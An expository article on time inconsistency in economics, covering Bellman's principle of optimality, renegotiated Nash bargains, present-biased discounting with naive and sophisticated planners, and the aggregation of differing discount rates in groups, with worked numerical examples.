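# Time inconsistency of bargained and welfare-maximising policy paths

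## When the remainder of an optimal plan stays optimal

Time inconsistency occurs when the rule that selected a plan as the best from today onward is applied again later and selects something different from the rest of that plan, even though events have gone exactly as expected. The plan may belong to a government, a family or a group of states. The rule may be to maximise some measure of total welfare, as a planner would, or it may describe how several parties strike a bargain. The problem is greatest for long plans because there are more later dates at which they can be reopened.

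A simple example shows how this can happen. Two towns, Aston and Barrow, can afford a road crew together but not separately. In the first year the crew can work only in Aston, where its work is worth 10 to the town. In the second year it has 20 weeks, each worth 1 to whichever town gets it. The towns choose the split that maximises the product of their gains, a rule that Nash proposed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). If Aston gets *a* weeks in the second year, the product is (10 + *a*)(20 − *a*), which is largest at *a* = 5. Barrow is therefore due 15 weeks, and each town gains 15 over the two years. A year later, Aston's first-year work is finished and the towns apply the same rule to the second year alone. The product is now *a*(20 − *a*), which is largest when each town gets 10 weeks. Barrow gets five weeks fewer than planned, although neither town's information or preferences have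 changed.

A *path* is a list of actions, one for each date, together with their results. The *state* at a date is everything that affects which actions are still available and what they yield. The *continuation* of a path is the part that remains after its first periods. *Re-optimisation* means applying the same rule again at a later date, from the state reached by then. The fair test compares the continuation with the path that re-optimisation gives from that same state.

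The remainder of an optimal plan stays optimal if it is still the best use of the resources that are left. Suppose a planner has seven tonnes of grain for three years, values each year's consumption by its logarithm, and multiplies payoffs by a discount factor of ½ for each year of delay. The best path is to eat 4, 2 and 1 tonnes. After the first year, three tonnes remain, and the best way to divide them over the last two years is still 2 and 1. The planner is therefore consistent, although the drop from 4 tonnes to 2 is easy to mistake for inconsistency.

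### Bellman's principle of optimality

The mathematician Richard Bellman stated this observation in general form. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) was looking for a way to avoid comparing every possible sequence of decisions, which soon becomes unmanageable as the number of stages grows. He pointed out that it is enough to have a rule that gives the right decision for each state. His principle of optimality holds that whatever the first decisions were, the remaining ones must be optimal "with regard to the state resulting from the first decisions".

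Bellman called the principle intuitive, and for the problems he had in mind it is. It is not true of every criterion, however. Let V₀ be the criterion by which the first planner ranks whole paths, u₀ the payoff of the first period, and V₁ the criterion that the planner of the next period will actually use. The principle holds if

V₀(path) = F(u₀, V₁(continuation)),

where F increases in its second argument. To see why, take a best path and suppose that, from the state it leads to, some other continuation has a higher V₁. That continuation was already open to the first planner, who could have scheduled it after the same first step. Since F is increasing, the altered path would have had a higher V₀. But then the original path was not the best one, which contradicts the assumption.

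A discounted sum with one constant discount factor δ passes the test:

V₀ = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + … = u₀ + δ(u₁ + δu₂ + …) = u₀ + δV₁.

The next planner will maximise the expression in brackets, and multiplying it by a positive number does not change the ranking of continuations. F need not be a sum. Economists also use criteria that are defined only recursively, and the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) shows how to turn several of them into valuations of a whole lifetime.

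Whether the remainder stays optimal depends heavily on V₁ being the later planner's own criterion. With discount weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.4 for delays of zero, one and two years, the first planner's sum also splits into u₀ + 0.5(u₁ + 0.8u₂). But next year, a planner who counts delay from that year will maximise u₁ + 0.5u₂, which ranks some plans differently.

Cohen and Elliott (2009), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, prove that a condition of this kind is both necessary and sufficient for every optimal choice to be time consistent, whatever compact set of policies the planner has to choose from. The condition is that if two paths coincide up to some later date, and the criterion at that date ranks one at least as high as the other, then the earlier criterion does so too. A criterion that violates this condition will cause inconsistency for some set of policies, but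 may not in a particular problem. For example, an investor who may only buy and hold is consistent because there is nothing left to decide.

An optimal plan can also stop being optimal when the criterion is only weakly increasing. For example, a planner might minimise the larger of two yearly costs, where the first is 10 whatever happens and the second can be 4 or 6. Both plans have a maximum yearly cost of 10, so the one that costs 6 in the second year is optimal at the outset but not a year later. Pichler, Liu and Shapiro (2018) show in *Risk averse stochastic programming* that if the criterion is recursive and strictly increasing, every optimal plan is time consistent. If it is only weakly increasing, a unique optimal plan is still time consistent, but when several plans tie, some may not be.

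### Weighted sums and Nash bargains

With several parties there are several payoffs to a path, and the rule has to combine them. Write v₁ and v₂ for the total payoffs of two parties. An agreement is efficient if no available alternative makes one party better off without making the other worse off. When the set of feasible payoffs is convex, every efficient agreement maximises some weighted sum

λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂,

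and the numbers λ₁ and λ₂ are the *Pareto weights*. If the parties share one discount factor and the weights stay fixed, this sum is today's weighted payoff plus δ times the same weighted sum for the later periods. Bellman's condition holds and the continuation stays optimal.

Bargaining theory adds a *disagreement point* (d₁, d₂), the payoffs that the parties get if they fail to agree. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the feasible agreement, with v₁ ≥ d₁ and v₂ ≥ d₂, that maximises

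(v₁ − d₁)(v₂ − d₂).

A common extension raises each gain to a power, η₁ or η₂, representing that party's bargaining power. At the agreement, maximising the product has the same first-order conditions as maximising a weighted sum in which party *i* has the weight ηᵢ/(vᵢ − dᵢ), its bargaining power divided by its gain. Marín-Solano (2022), in *Dynamic Bargaining and Time-Consistency*, derives weights of this form for parties who can bargain again at every moment. The bargain determines these weights, so they change when the gains change.

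That explains Barrow's lost weeks. Over two years the plan gives each town a gain of 15, so their implied weights are equal and there is no reason to shift a week from one to the other. From the second year on, the plan gives Aston 5 and Barrow 15, so a week for Aston now weighs three times as much as a week for Barrow. The second-year product is 75 for the planned split and 100 for the equal one, while the two-year products are 225 and 200. The two rankings are opposed, so no increasing F can connect them as Bellman's condition requires. Other criteria can fail in the same way. Carraway, Moskowitz and Morin (1990) noted that criteria built from several objectives easily break the monotonicity on which dynamic programming depends, and gave this as the reason such applications had been rare.

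### Three properties of preferences over time

Writers on time inconsistency often conflate three properties that concern different comparisons. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates them for single dated payments. Let (x, s) be a payment of x at date s, ~ mean indifference, t and t′ be two dates of evaluation, and p and q be two delays.

| Property | Formal statement |
|---|---|
| Stationarity | at t, (x, t+p) ~ (y, t+q) ⇔ at t, (x, t′+p) ~ (y, t′+q) |
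| Time invariance | at t, (x, t+p) ~ (y, t+q) ⇔ at t′, (x, t′+p) ~ (y, t′+q) |
| Time consistency | at t, (x, t′+p) ~ (y, t′+q) ⇔ at t′, (x, t′+p) ~ (y, t′+q) |

Stationarity means that delaying both payments by the same amount does not change how the person ranks them today. Time invariance means that the ranking stays the same when the date of evaluation and both payments move forward together. Time consistency means that the ranking stays the same when the date of evaluation moves forward but the payments keep their calendar dates.

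Any two of the properties imply the third. The table contains only three different indifference statements: today's view of the near pair, today's view of the distant pair, and the later view of the distant pair. Each property makes two of them equivalent, so any two properties make all three equivalent. No single property implies another. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a preference about having wine on day 10, which can violate stationarity because it is tied to that date, even though the person's earlier and later selves agree about day 10. In the 1950s, Robert Strotz analysed the opposite case, in which preferences are time invariant but inconsistent because they favour whatever is immediate.

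Halevy tested the distinction on first-year economics students in Vancouver. He asked them what payment in a week they would accept instead of $100 now, and what payment in week 5 they would accept instead of $100 in week 4. Four weeks later, he asked the second question again, when the $100 was available immediately. Stationarity, invariance and consistency each imply that a different pair of the three answers will be equal. More than half of the students were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences, and about half of the time-inconsistent students were stationary. The table implies that this last group violated time invariance. Halevy considers a change in the students' need for cash as one possible explanation, but finds that it does not fully account for the results.

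The separation predates the experiment. In 1964, Tjalling Koopmans and co-authors warned that their postulates, including stationarity, were "concerned with only one ordering", the one that guides decisions today (quoted in Millner and Heal, 2016, *Collective Intertemporal Choice*). Millner and Heal define the properties for whole streams of consumption. Time consistency then requires that today's ranking of two streams with the same first period agree with tomorrow's ranking of what follows, which is very nearly Bellman's condition again. They examine a dispute over whether groups must be time-inconsistent, which depends on whether one also requires time invariance.

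### On the planned path and off it

Everything so far concerns a plan that everyone has followed. Hungerländer (2008), in *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory*, follows Tamer Başar in calling a solution *weakly time consistent* if its remainder solves the remaining problem when everyone has kept to it, and *strongly time consistent* if its remainder does so after any permissible earlier behaviour. Game theorists call the strong property subgame perfection.

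In the grain store example, the plan "eat 4, then 2, then 1" is only weakly consistent. If the planner eats just one tonne in the first year, six remain, and continuing with 2 and 1 would leave three tonnes to rot. The rule "eat four-sevenths of the stock, then two-thirds, then all of it" prescribes the same 4, 2 and 1 on the planned path, but it remains optimal from any stock. Bellman's wording, "whatever the initial state and initial decisions are", describes this strong property, which an optimal plan may lack. Porteus (1975), in *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality*, gives a counterexample in which a plan prescribes a foolish action in a state that occurs with probability zero. The action does not lower the plan's expected value, so the plan still counts as optimal.

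Marín-Solano explains that "time-consistent" has a second meaning in the literature on cooperative games. It describes an agreement under which, at every date along the path, each party does at least as well as it would without cooperation. He calls the general requirement dynamic individual rationality. The two meanings differ because a bargain can leave every party with a gain at every date and still be replaced when the parties bargain again, as the towns' first plan is.

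Acting on news is consistent with a plan that already provided for it. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, begin with a manager who fixes a list of actions in advance and then finds the stock slightly different from its predicted level. The listed actions are no longer optimal. If the manager had planned a rule that depends on the stock, the rule would still be optimal and only the action would differ. A fishery that cuts its catch after a poor count, as its plan prescribed, is still following that plan. So is a planner who takes the action the plan prescribes for conditions after a flood.

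It is sometimes less obvious what the state should include. Carpentier and colleagues add a requirement that some final condition hold with a given probability, such as a 90 per cent chance that a reservoir ends the season above a certain level. The best strategy may then tolerate failure in the driest scenarios. A planner in one of those scenarios who imposes the 90 per cent requirement afresh will want to depart from the original strategy. The inconsistency disappears once the state includes enough information about the requirement. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) constructs such a state by adding one variable, which accumulates changes in the outlook for meeting the constraint as news arrives.

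Even when the state is properly specified, a planner's attitude to risk can stop the remainder of an optimal plan from being optimal. A planner might judge a random total cost by its average over the worst tenth of cases, and repeat that calculation at each later date. This criterion is not recursive. Pichler and colleagues report that in a standard class of risk measures (coherent ones that depend only on the probability distribution of the cost), only the expected cost and the worst possible cost are recursive.

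### Ways the principle can fail

- The discount on a payoff depends on its delay, so the relative weight of two fixed dates changes as they come nearer.
- The parties discount at different constant rates, and the later planner returns to the original Pareto weights although the first plan had implicitly shifted them toward the patient.
- The parties strike the Nash bargain again and count only the gains still to come.
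- A party that has seen how a gamble turned out no longer wants the insurance it agreed to beforehand.
- The people who made the plan give way to others with different preferences.
- Other people have already acted on a promise, and the later planner optimises as if nobody had made it.
- The horizon moves with the calendar, as it does under the ten-day and one-year risk limits of the Basel II banking rules that Cohen and Elliott discuss, so that later reviews count dates which earlier ones ignored.
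- The criterion is insensitive to some later payoffs, and a wasteful continuation ties for first place at the start.

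## One planner whose discount rate depends on delay

A single planner can abandon a plan even when nothing unexpected happens and nobody disagrees, if the weight on a future payoff depends on how far away it is. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied someone who has a fixed stock of goods and decides how quickly to consume it. He might give special weight to drinking champagne on 26 September. That weight stays the same as the day approaches if the reason for it is that the day is his birthday, but changes if the reason is only that the day is some months off. When the weights change, a plan that was best under the old ones may not be best under the new ones.

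### Why the discount rate has to be constant

Let λ(s) be the weight that the planner gives to a payoff *s* years away, with λ(0) = 1, and let C(t) be consumption at date *t*. At date τ the planner chooses the rest of the path, up to a final date T, to maximise

∫ λ(t − τ) u(C(t)) dt

subject to what is left of the stock. On the best path, moving a little consumption from one date to another brings no gain, so the discounted marginal utility λ(t − τ)u′(C(t)) is the same at every remaining date. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to *t* gives

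λ′(t − τ)/λ(t − τ) = −[du′(C(t))/dt]/u′(C(t)).

The left-hand side is minus the discount rate at a delay of t − τ, and the right-hand side depends only on the consumption path. If the plan made at date 0 is still best at date τ, the same path satisfies the equation for both dates, so λ′(t)/λ(t) = λ′(t − τ)/λ(t − τ). Consistency at every τ therefore requires the same discount rate at every delay, which means exponential discounting, λ(s) = kˢ for some constant *k*.

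The result assumes that weights depend on delay alone. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, gives the more general condition. Planning is consistent exactly when δ(s, t), the weight given at date *t* to date *s*, equals σ(s)/σ(t) for some function σ. A planner who always discounts at 5 per cent for the years before 2050 and at 2 per cent for the years after it meets this condition, but one who applies 5 per cent to the next 25 years and 2 per cent to later ones, always counting from today, does not.

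Economists most often describe such planners with *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, which Phelps and Pollak introduced in 1968 in a model of successive generations. The weights on successive periods are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. When β is below 1, the planner discounts all future periods by an extra factor of β relative to the present, and discounts at a constant rate from one future period to the next. With β = ½ and δ = 1, a planner looking ahead from before year five values a payoff of 10 in year five at 5 and a payoff of 15 in year six at 7.5, and so prefers the larger payoff. In year five, the smaller payoff is immediate and worth 10, while the larger is still worth 7.5, so the planner now prefers the smaller one.

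The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites psychological experiments suggesting that people and other animals often reverse their preferences in this way. But as Halevy's experiment showed, a reversal alone does not prove that discounting is the cause. The pattern can also arise without any individual bias. De-Paz, Marín-Solano and Navas (2011), in *Time Consistent Pareto Solutions in Common Access Resource Games with Asymmetric Players*, note that a group whose members share a utility function but have different constant discount rates acts like a single planner whose rate varies with delay. Some governments also prescribe a discount rate that falls with delay for evaluating long-lived projects.

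### A cake over three periods

Suppose a planner has a cake of size 1 to eat over three periods, values each period's consumption by its logarithm, and gives every later period a weight of one half. This is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = ½ and δ = 1. In period one she maximises

ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃.

With log utility, marginal utility is 1/c, so the first-order condition makes consumption proportional to the weights. The best plan is to eat 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

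In period two, half of the cake is left. Period two now has a weight of 1, and period three still has a weight of ½. Under the original plan, a crumb is worth 1/(1/4) = 4 in period two and only ½/(1/4) = 2 in period three, so the planner moves some cake from period three to period two. She divides the remaining half in the ratio two to one, which gives 1/3 and 1/6 of the original cake, so period three gets a third less than she first planned.

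In each period, a *naive* planner works out the best plan under her current weights, expects to follow it, and carries out only the first step. The resulting path, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6, consists of first steps from different plans. How far she strays from a plan depends on how often she reconsiders. *Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2024) assumes that people can control themselves over short spells, so its naive investor keeps to each plan until the next review date.

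A *committed* planner makes the original plan binding in period one. The plan 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 is worth about 0.059 more, by her period-one weights, than the path she would otherwise follow. She would give up as much as 2.9 per cent of the whole cake to bind herself, since that loss would just offset the gain. Strotz thought that people often make such sacrifices. His examples were savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to receive a nine-month salary in twelve instalments, which cost him interest. He thought stronger commitments were rare because people who do not know their future tastes or opportunities will also make sacrifices to keep their options open.

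Commitment favours one date's preferences over another's. In period two, the planner would rather split the remaining cake into 1/3 and 1/6 than 1/4 and 1/4. Strotz doubted that anyone could say which date's preferences should count. He compared the person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest always controls the estate and is always the next to die. He suggested letting people bind themselves as long as the binding period starts a couple of years later. This has some appeal in the cake example, because the planner in period one weighs periods two and three equally and has no reason to favour either. Strotz saw the same pattern in public decisions to balance a budget "not this year, but next".

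### Planning around one's later selves

The remaining response, which Strotz called consistent planning, is for people who foresee the problem but cannot bind themselves. Such a *sophisticated* planner looks for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". The cake problem can be solved this way by working backwards. In period three she will eat whatever is left. In period two she will eat two-thirds of the stock she finds. In period one she therefore maximises

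ln c₁ + ½ ln[⅔(1 − c₁)] + ½ ln[⅓(1 − c₁)],

which equals ln c₁ + ln(1 − c₁) plus a constant. The best choice is c₁ = 1/2, and the path is again 1/2, 1/3, 1/6.

Strotz got the general solution wrong. In his calculation, each self (the planner at one date) could rearrange consumption within her own short interval but took the amount left for later as given. He concluded that the planner should act as if she always discounted at the rate that applies to the immediate future. In the cake example, this rule corresponds to a constant discount factor of ½, which gives 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The planner would keep to that plan in period two, but it is not the best of the plans she would keep to, because eating only half the cake first is better by her period-one weights. According to Tyson, Pollak found the error in 1968, and the correction led to a long debate about the right notion of equilibrium.

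Peleg and Yaari (1973) treated the planner at each date as a separate player, or "self", in a game. A *Strotz–Pollak equilibrium* is a rule that prescribes an action for every date and state, such that no self can gain by departing from it while later selves follow it. *Who Are I* (2021), a survey of time inconsistency, uses this definition. Because the rule covers every state, it is strongly time consistent.

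Naive and sophisticated planners eat the cake in the same way because utility is logarithmic. Each later self eats a fixed fraction of what she finds, and the logarithm of that amount is the logarithm of the fraction plus the logarithm of the stock. The fractions therefore only add constants to utility, and the naive planner's mistake about them does not affect her first-period choice. As *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* describes, logarithmic utility also means that the path both planners follow maximises a utility function that never changes. Here that function is ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃, with each weight attached to a fixed period. Someone who saw only how much the planner ate each period could not tell that she had ever changed her mind.

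Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?*, use the more general utility function u(c) = c^(1−θ)/(1 − θ), where a larger θ means a stronger preference for even consumption and θ = 1 is the logarithmic case. For any discount weights, the sophisticated planner saves at least as large a share as the naive one if θ is above 1, and at most as large a share if θ is below 1.

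| First-period share of the cake | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| θ = ½ | 66.7% | 69.0% |
| θ = 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| θ = 2 | 41.4% | 41.1% |

When θ is below 1, making a present-biased person aware of her bias leads her to save less. She sees that her later selves will spend much of what she leaves on themselves, so she spends more now. Groneck and colleagues' result depends on each self consuming a fixed fraction of wealth, and they show that it breaks down when the planner faces risky wages or borrowing limits.

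### What can go wrong with the equilibrium

A planner who foresees its later choices can still end up with a path that is worse for all its selves than another feasible one. Suppose a planner with the same weights, 1 now and ½ for every later period, looks after a machine for four periods. Maintenance in any of the first three periods costs 1 immediately and brings 1.5 in the next period. Each self values that benefit at only 0.75, so in equilibrium nobody maintains the machine and every self gets zero. If the first three selves maintained it, the net payoffs over the four periods would be −1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The four selves would value this path, each from its own period onward, at 0.25, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.5, so all of them would be better off than in equilibrium.

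*Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?* (2023) constructs a continuous-time problem with the same defect, in which another plan dominates the only equilibrium. The paper questions why a person's successive selves should play noncooperatively. The machine example suggests that they do so because, by period three, the planner has already received the benefit of earlier maintenance and gains by skipping her own, so she will not follow the better path unless something binds her to it.

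*Who Are I* points out that the sophisticated path is not always better than the naive one in the long run. In the cake problem with θ = ½, the naive path gives higher total utility if all three periods count equally.

There may also be many equilibria, in which case knowing a planner's preferences is not enough to predict what she will do. With a last period and a single best action at every step, working backwards gives only one equilibrium. If the machine can run for ever, there is no last period to start from. Let δ be 0.9, so that the weights are 1, 0.45, 0.405 and so on. Never maintaining the machine is still an equilibrium, because one round of maintenance is worth −1 + 0.45 × 1.5 = −0.325 if no later self continues. But maintaining it as long as every earlier self has done so, and stopping for good after any lapse, is also an equilibrium, because continuing is then worth 1.25 more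 than stopping. *Me, myself and I* (2020) cites a result of Vieille and Weibull that infinite-horizon problems with non-exponential discounting usually have several solutions with different payoffs.

Sometimes consistent planning has no solution at all. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, build on an example by Peleg and Yaari. Their planner lives for four periods, values consumption at its amount, and again gives every later period a weight of ½. In period one she picks a number *g* between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes 1 − *g*. In period two she has two options:

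- consume 0.4 now and 1 in each of the last two periods;
- consume 1 now and leave her period-three self to choose between *g* at once and 1 in period four.

In period three she will take *g* if it is more than ½ and wait if it is less. Foreseeing this, she takes the first option in period two when *g* is above ½, and the second when it is below. In period one she wants the first option to be taken with *g* as small as possible, but there is no smallest number above ½. Setting *g* to exactly ½ does not work, because her period-three self is then indifferent, and consistent planning breaks the tie the way her period-two self prefers.

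Settling that tie differently would give this example a consistent plan. But Gul and Pesendorfer prove that some decision problem has no consistent plan whenever there are more than three periods, consumption can vary continuously, and the selves disagree even over small stakes. The cake problem has one because each self has a single best share whatever the size of the stock. Whether a consistent plan exists therefore depends on the available choices as well as on the discounting.

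### Continuous time

Much of the modern theory lets time run continuously, and there the definition of equilibrium needs more care. Changing consumption at a single instant has no effect on total payoff, so if each self controlled only her own instant, every plan would count as an equilibrium. Ekeland and Lazrak (2006), in *Being serious about non-commitment*, instead let the planner at date *t* control a short interval of length ε. Let J(c) be her payoff from the rule *c*, and J(c_ε) her payoff if she departs from it during that interval only. The rule is an equilibrium if, at every date and state and for every such departure,

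[J(c) − J(c_ε)]/ε

has a limit of at least zero as ε shrinks to zero. In other words, no self can gain at a positive rate by deviating briefly.

The equation for these equilibria resembles Bellman's but has an extra term that depends on the whole future path, because the present self cannot summarise the future by her successor's valuation of it. Ekeland and Lazrak apply the theory to economic growth and find that non-constant discounting can leave the long-run level of capital undetermined, so there can again be many equilibria.

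Tomas Björk and co-authors extended this approach to a broad class of random problems in which the current state contains all the relevant history, and *Me, myself and I* extends it to problems in which earlier history also matters. *Equilibria for Time-inconsistent Regular-singular Control Problems with Non-exponential Discount* (2026) allows sudden adjustments as well as gradual ones.

Possamaï and Rossato (2025) discuss a weakness of this definition in *Variance strikes back*. Dividing by ε hides any gain that shrinks faster than ε, so a self may still profit slightly from deviating. A *strong* equilibrium rules out any gain from deviating over sufficiently short intervals, but some problems have no strong equilibrium. Mathematicians have since proposed intermediate definitions, and the appropriate one may depend on the problem.

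### Games among inconsistent planners

When several such planners interact, each has to anticipate her own later selves and the other planners. Huang and Zhou (2021), in *A Time-Inconsistent Dynkin Game*, study two players who each decide when to stop. In their application, two firms negotiate a joint project, and each holds out for the other to accept worse terms. Each firm considers only strategies that its own later decision-makers would carry out, and picks the best one against the other firm's strategy. A firm less impatient than its rival always gets its way, and one that is much more impatient always gives in. Whether an equilibrium exists depends on a condition about how payoffs are expected to change over time, and Huang and Zhou give an example where the condition fails and there is no equilibrium.

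Possamaï and Rossato study continuous-time games with any finite number of players. Their players are time-inconsistent because they dislike variance, rather than because of how they discount, but the two levels of anticipation are the same. The number of equations grows with the number of players, so Possamaï and Rossato also study the limit of a very large population, in which each player responds to the distribution of everyone else's behaviour. If that limiting game has a unique equilibrium, the equilibria of symmetric games with finitely many players converge to it, and the rate of convergence can be calculated.

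## Several parties with different constant discount rates

A group can abandon its own plans even if every member discounts at a constant rate and so would keep to any plan made alone. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give the example of Constantine, whose discount factor is 0.5, and Patience, whose factor is 0.8. They consume everything jointly and choose the option with the larger total discounted value. They can have something worth 10 to each of them now, or something worth 15 to each a period later. The first option has a total value of 10 + 10 = 20 and the second 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are one period further away, the totals are 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. One period later, the totals are 20 and 19.5 again, so they take the 10.

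Their individual preferences don't change. Constantine prefers the 10 at every date, and Patience prefers the 15. But a payoff *t* periods away enters their total with the weight 0.5ᵗ + 0.8ᵗ, and Constantine's part, 0.5ᵗ, shrinks faster. His share of the weight is half for the present, 38 per cent for the next period, and less than 1 per cent for a period ten steps ahead. Plans for distant dates therefore mostly follow Patience's preferences, and Constantine regains his influence when those dates arrive.

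The pair's joint discount factor from one period to the next is 0.65 at first, then 0.68, then 0.72, and it approaches 0.8. The pair prefers to wait for 15 rather than take 10 a period earlier only if this factor is above two-thirds, so it will not wait over the first period but will over the second. Jackson and Yariv prove that every group whose members share a utility function and maximise a weighted sum is *present-biased* if at least two members with different discount factors have positive weight. This means that postponing two options equally can switch the group's preference from the earlier one to the later one, but never the reverse.

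If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a delay of *t* periods is ∫₀¹ xᵗ dx = 1/(1 + t), a standard form of hyperbolic discounting. An economist who fits a single representative consumer to such a population could therefore find present bias even though no member is present-biased.

### An impossibility theorem

Adding up utilities is only one way to combine preferences, but Jackson and Yariv show that other methods run into the same trouble. In their setting all members consume the same stream c₁, c₂, and so on. Member *i* values it at the sum of δᵢᵗuᵢ(cₜ), where the discount factor δᵢ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the utility function uᵢ is smooth and increasing. The group ranks streams by a smooth collective utility function, which must satisfy two conditions:

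- *Unanimity*: if every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
- *Time consistency*, as Jackson and Yariv define it: the group's ranking of two streams stays the same if both begin one period later, after identical first-period consumption, and it does not depend on periods in which the two streams coincide.

Under these conditions, the group's discount factor must equal that of one of its members. If no two members have the same factor, that member is a dictator, meaning that the group ranks streams as he or she does. Which member is the dictator may depend on the members' preferences.

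The proof starts from a result that Koopmans published in 1960, which implies that the group's function must be a discounted sum with a single factor δ. Suppose that no member has this factor. Take a constant stream and change consumption slightly in three successive periods, by +a, −b and +c. Over small changes utility is nearly linear, so someone with discount factor *x* values the change in proportion to

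a − bx + cx².

If δ lies between the factors of two members, one can choose a, b and c to make this quadratic negative only on a narrow interval around δ that contains no member's factor. Every member then gains from the change, but the collective function ranks it as a loss, which violates unanimity. Suppose Constantine and Patience compromise on a joint factor of 0.65. A change of +0.42, −1.30 and +1.00 is worth 0.02 to each of them, but −0.0025 at the compromise factor. If δ lies above or below every member's factor, a swap between two periods is enough to violate unanimity. The rest of the proof uses a similar construction over five periods to show that the group must also share the utility function of the member whose factor it has.

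The theorem requires members to have different discount factors. If they all have the same one, the group can average their utility functions and satisfy both conditions. The theorem also requires more than two periods. With only two, a group whose members share a utility function can discount at their average factor without overruling a unanimous preference.

Stéphane Zuber proved a related result in *The aggregation of preferences: can we ignore the past?* (2011). When each person can have a separate consumption stream, a planner can combine their preferences in a stationary and consistent way only if everyone has the same discount factor. Jackson and Yariv needed a different argument because everyone in their model shares one stream, which leaves far fewer alternatives on which to test unanimity. They note that an analogue of Zuber's theorem follows from theirs, but not the other way round.

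Majority voting has a different defect. In this example, three voters have discount factors of 0, ½ and 1, and there are two three-period streams that each differ slightly from a constant stream. The table shows how much each voter gains from each of the two streams relative to the constant one, assuming linear utility.

| Change in the three periods | Factor 0 | Factor ½ | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
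| A: +1, −6, +6 | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| B: +2, −6, +3 | +2 | −0.25 | −1 |

The first and third voters prefer A to the level stream, the first and second prefer B to A, and the second and third prefer the level stream to B. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle. Jackson and Yariv prove that such cycles exist whenever no majority of voters shares a discount factor, unless the available streams are restricted. So the voter with the median discount factor does not decide the outcome, although a median voter would if the choice concerned only one quantity.

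### Weights that evolve with the date

Millner and Heal accept the mathematics but not the conclusion that these groups must be time-inconsistent. Stationarity, the first part of Jackson and Yariv's consistency condition, does not guarantee that a group will keep to its plans unless the group's preferences are also time invariant. Jackson and Yariv note in a footnote that their definition resembles the usual one when people evaluate streams in the same way each period, an assumption that Millner and Heal drop.

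Let wᵢ(t) be the Pareto weight of party *i* at date *t*, and compare two paths that have the same first period. The first-period payoffs cancel. The group at date *t* therefore ranks the continuations by a sum in which party *i*'s own valuation of the continuation, counted from date *t* + 1, has the weight wᵢ(t)δᵢ. At date *t* + 1 the group ranks the same continuations with the weights wᵢ(t+1). The two rankings agree for all continuations if and only if the new weights are proportional to wᵢ(t)δᵢ. Repeating the step from date 0 onward gives

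wᵢ(t) = wᵢ(0)δᵢᵗ / Σⱼ wⱼ(0)δⱼᵗ.

The denominator only makes the weights add up to one. After one period, Constantine and Patience should have weights in the ratio 5 to 8. The weighted average value of the immediate option is then 10, and that of the later one is (5 × 7.5 + 8 × 12)/13, or about 10.27, so they wait for the 15 as planned.

With these weights, the group is consistent but not time invariant, because how it trades off the current period against the next changes as the years pass. It can be both only if all parties with positive weight have the same discount factor. The most patient party eventually has almost all the weight, but the shift is slow if the parties have similar discount factors. For example, if two parties with factors of 0.95 and 0.97 start with equal weights, the more patient one has about eight times the other's weight after a century. Weights can also shift because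 events bear out one party's forecasts, but here they shift without anyone learning anything.

The formula follows from the gains impatient and patient people can make by trading with each other. Suppose Constantine and Patience divide private consumption equally in every period. A small trade in which Constantine receives 0.7 of a unit now and gives up one unit in the next period would benefit both, since a unit next period is worth 0.5 of a unit now to him and 0.8 to her. An efficient plan includes many such trades. If each values consumption by its logarithm and they start with equal weights, Constantine's share of the total falls from 50 per cent to 38, 28 and 20 per cent over the following three periods. A planner who restores equal weights after the first period cancels Constantine's repayment, so the trade no longer benefits Patience.

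We can also describe the same group as maximising a weighted sum of the parties' lifetime utilities from date 0 onward, with weights that never change. By date *t*, the past part of each lifetime utility is fixed and cannot affect the choice. The remaining part of party *i*'s utility has been multiplied by δᵢᵗ, so the group behaves exactly as the formula requires. Millner and Heal point out that the parties' individual choices cannot show which description is right, because someone who discounts at a constant rate makes the same choices whether she looks forward from today or maximises her utility over a life that began earlier. Whether the group should be consistent or time invariant is therefore a separate judgement that the parties' individual preferences do not settle.

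### Ada and Bertha

Millner and Heal illustrate that judgement with twins. Ada and Bertha are equally wealthy, single and childless. On their 60th birthday they inherit the fortune of a cousin neither has met, who left no will. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A planner who thinks equal shares are fair gives each of them half. A time-consistent planner does not revise this split later, and each sister spends her share as she likes.

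A time-invariant planner who returns after ten years finds that Ada has spent much more than Bertha. Ada's past enjoyment can't be changed, so the planner faces the same problem as before, how to divide a sum of money between the two sisters. She gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada so that they again have equal amounts.

Suppose that each sister receives 100 and that savings earn no interest. Ada spends 10 per cent of what she has each year and Bertha 3 per cent, as they would with logarithmic utility, no fixed horizon and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.97 respectively. After ten years Ada has 35 left and Bertha 74. The time-invariant planner moves about 19 from Bertha to Ada. For the consistent planner, Ada's weight relative to Bertha's has fallen to (0.9/0.97)¹⁰, or 47 per cent, of its original level. Ada's 35 is also 47 per cent of Bertha's 74, so applying the evolving weights gives the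 same allocation as respecting the sisters' property.

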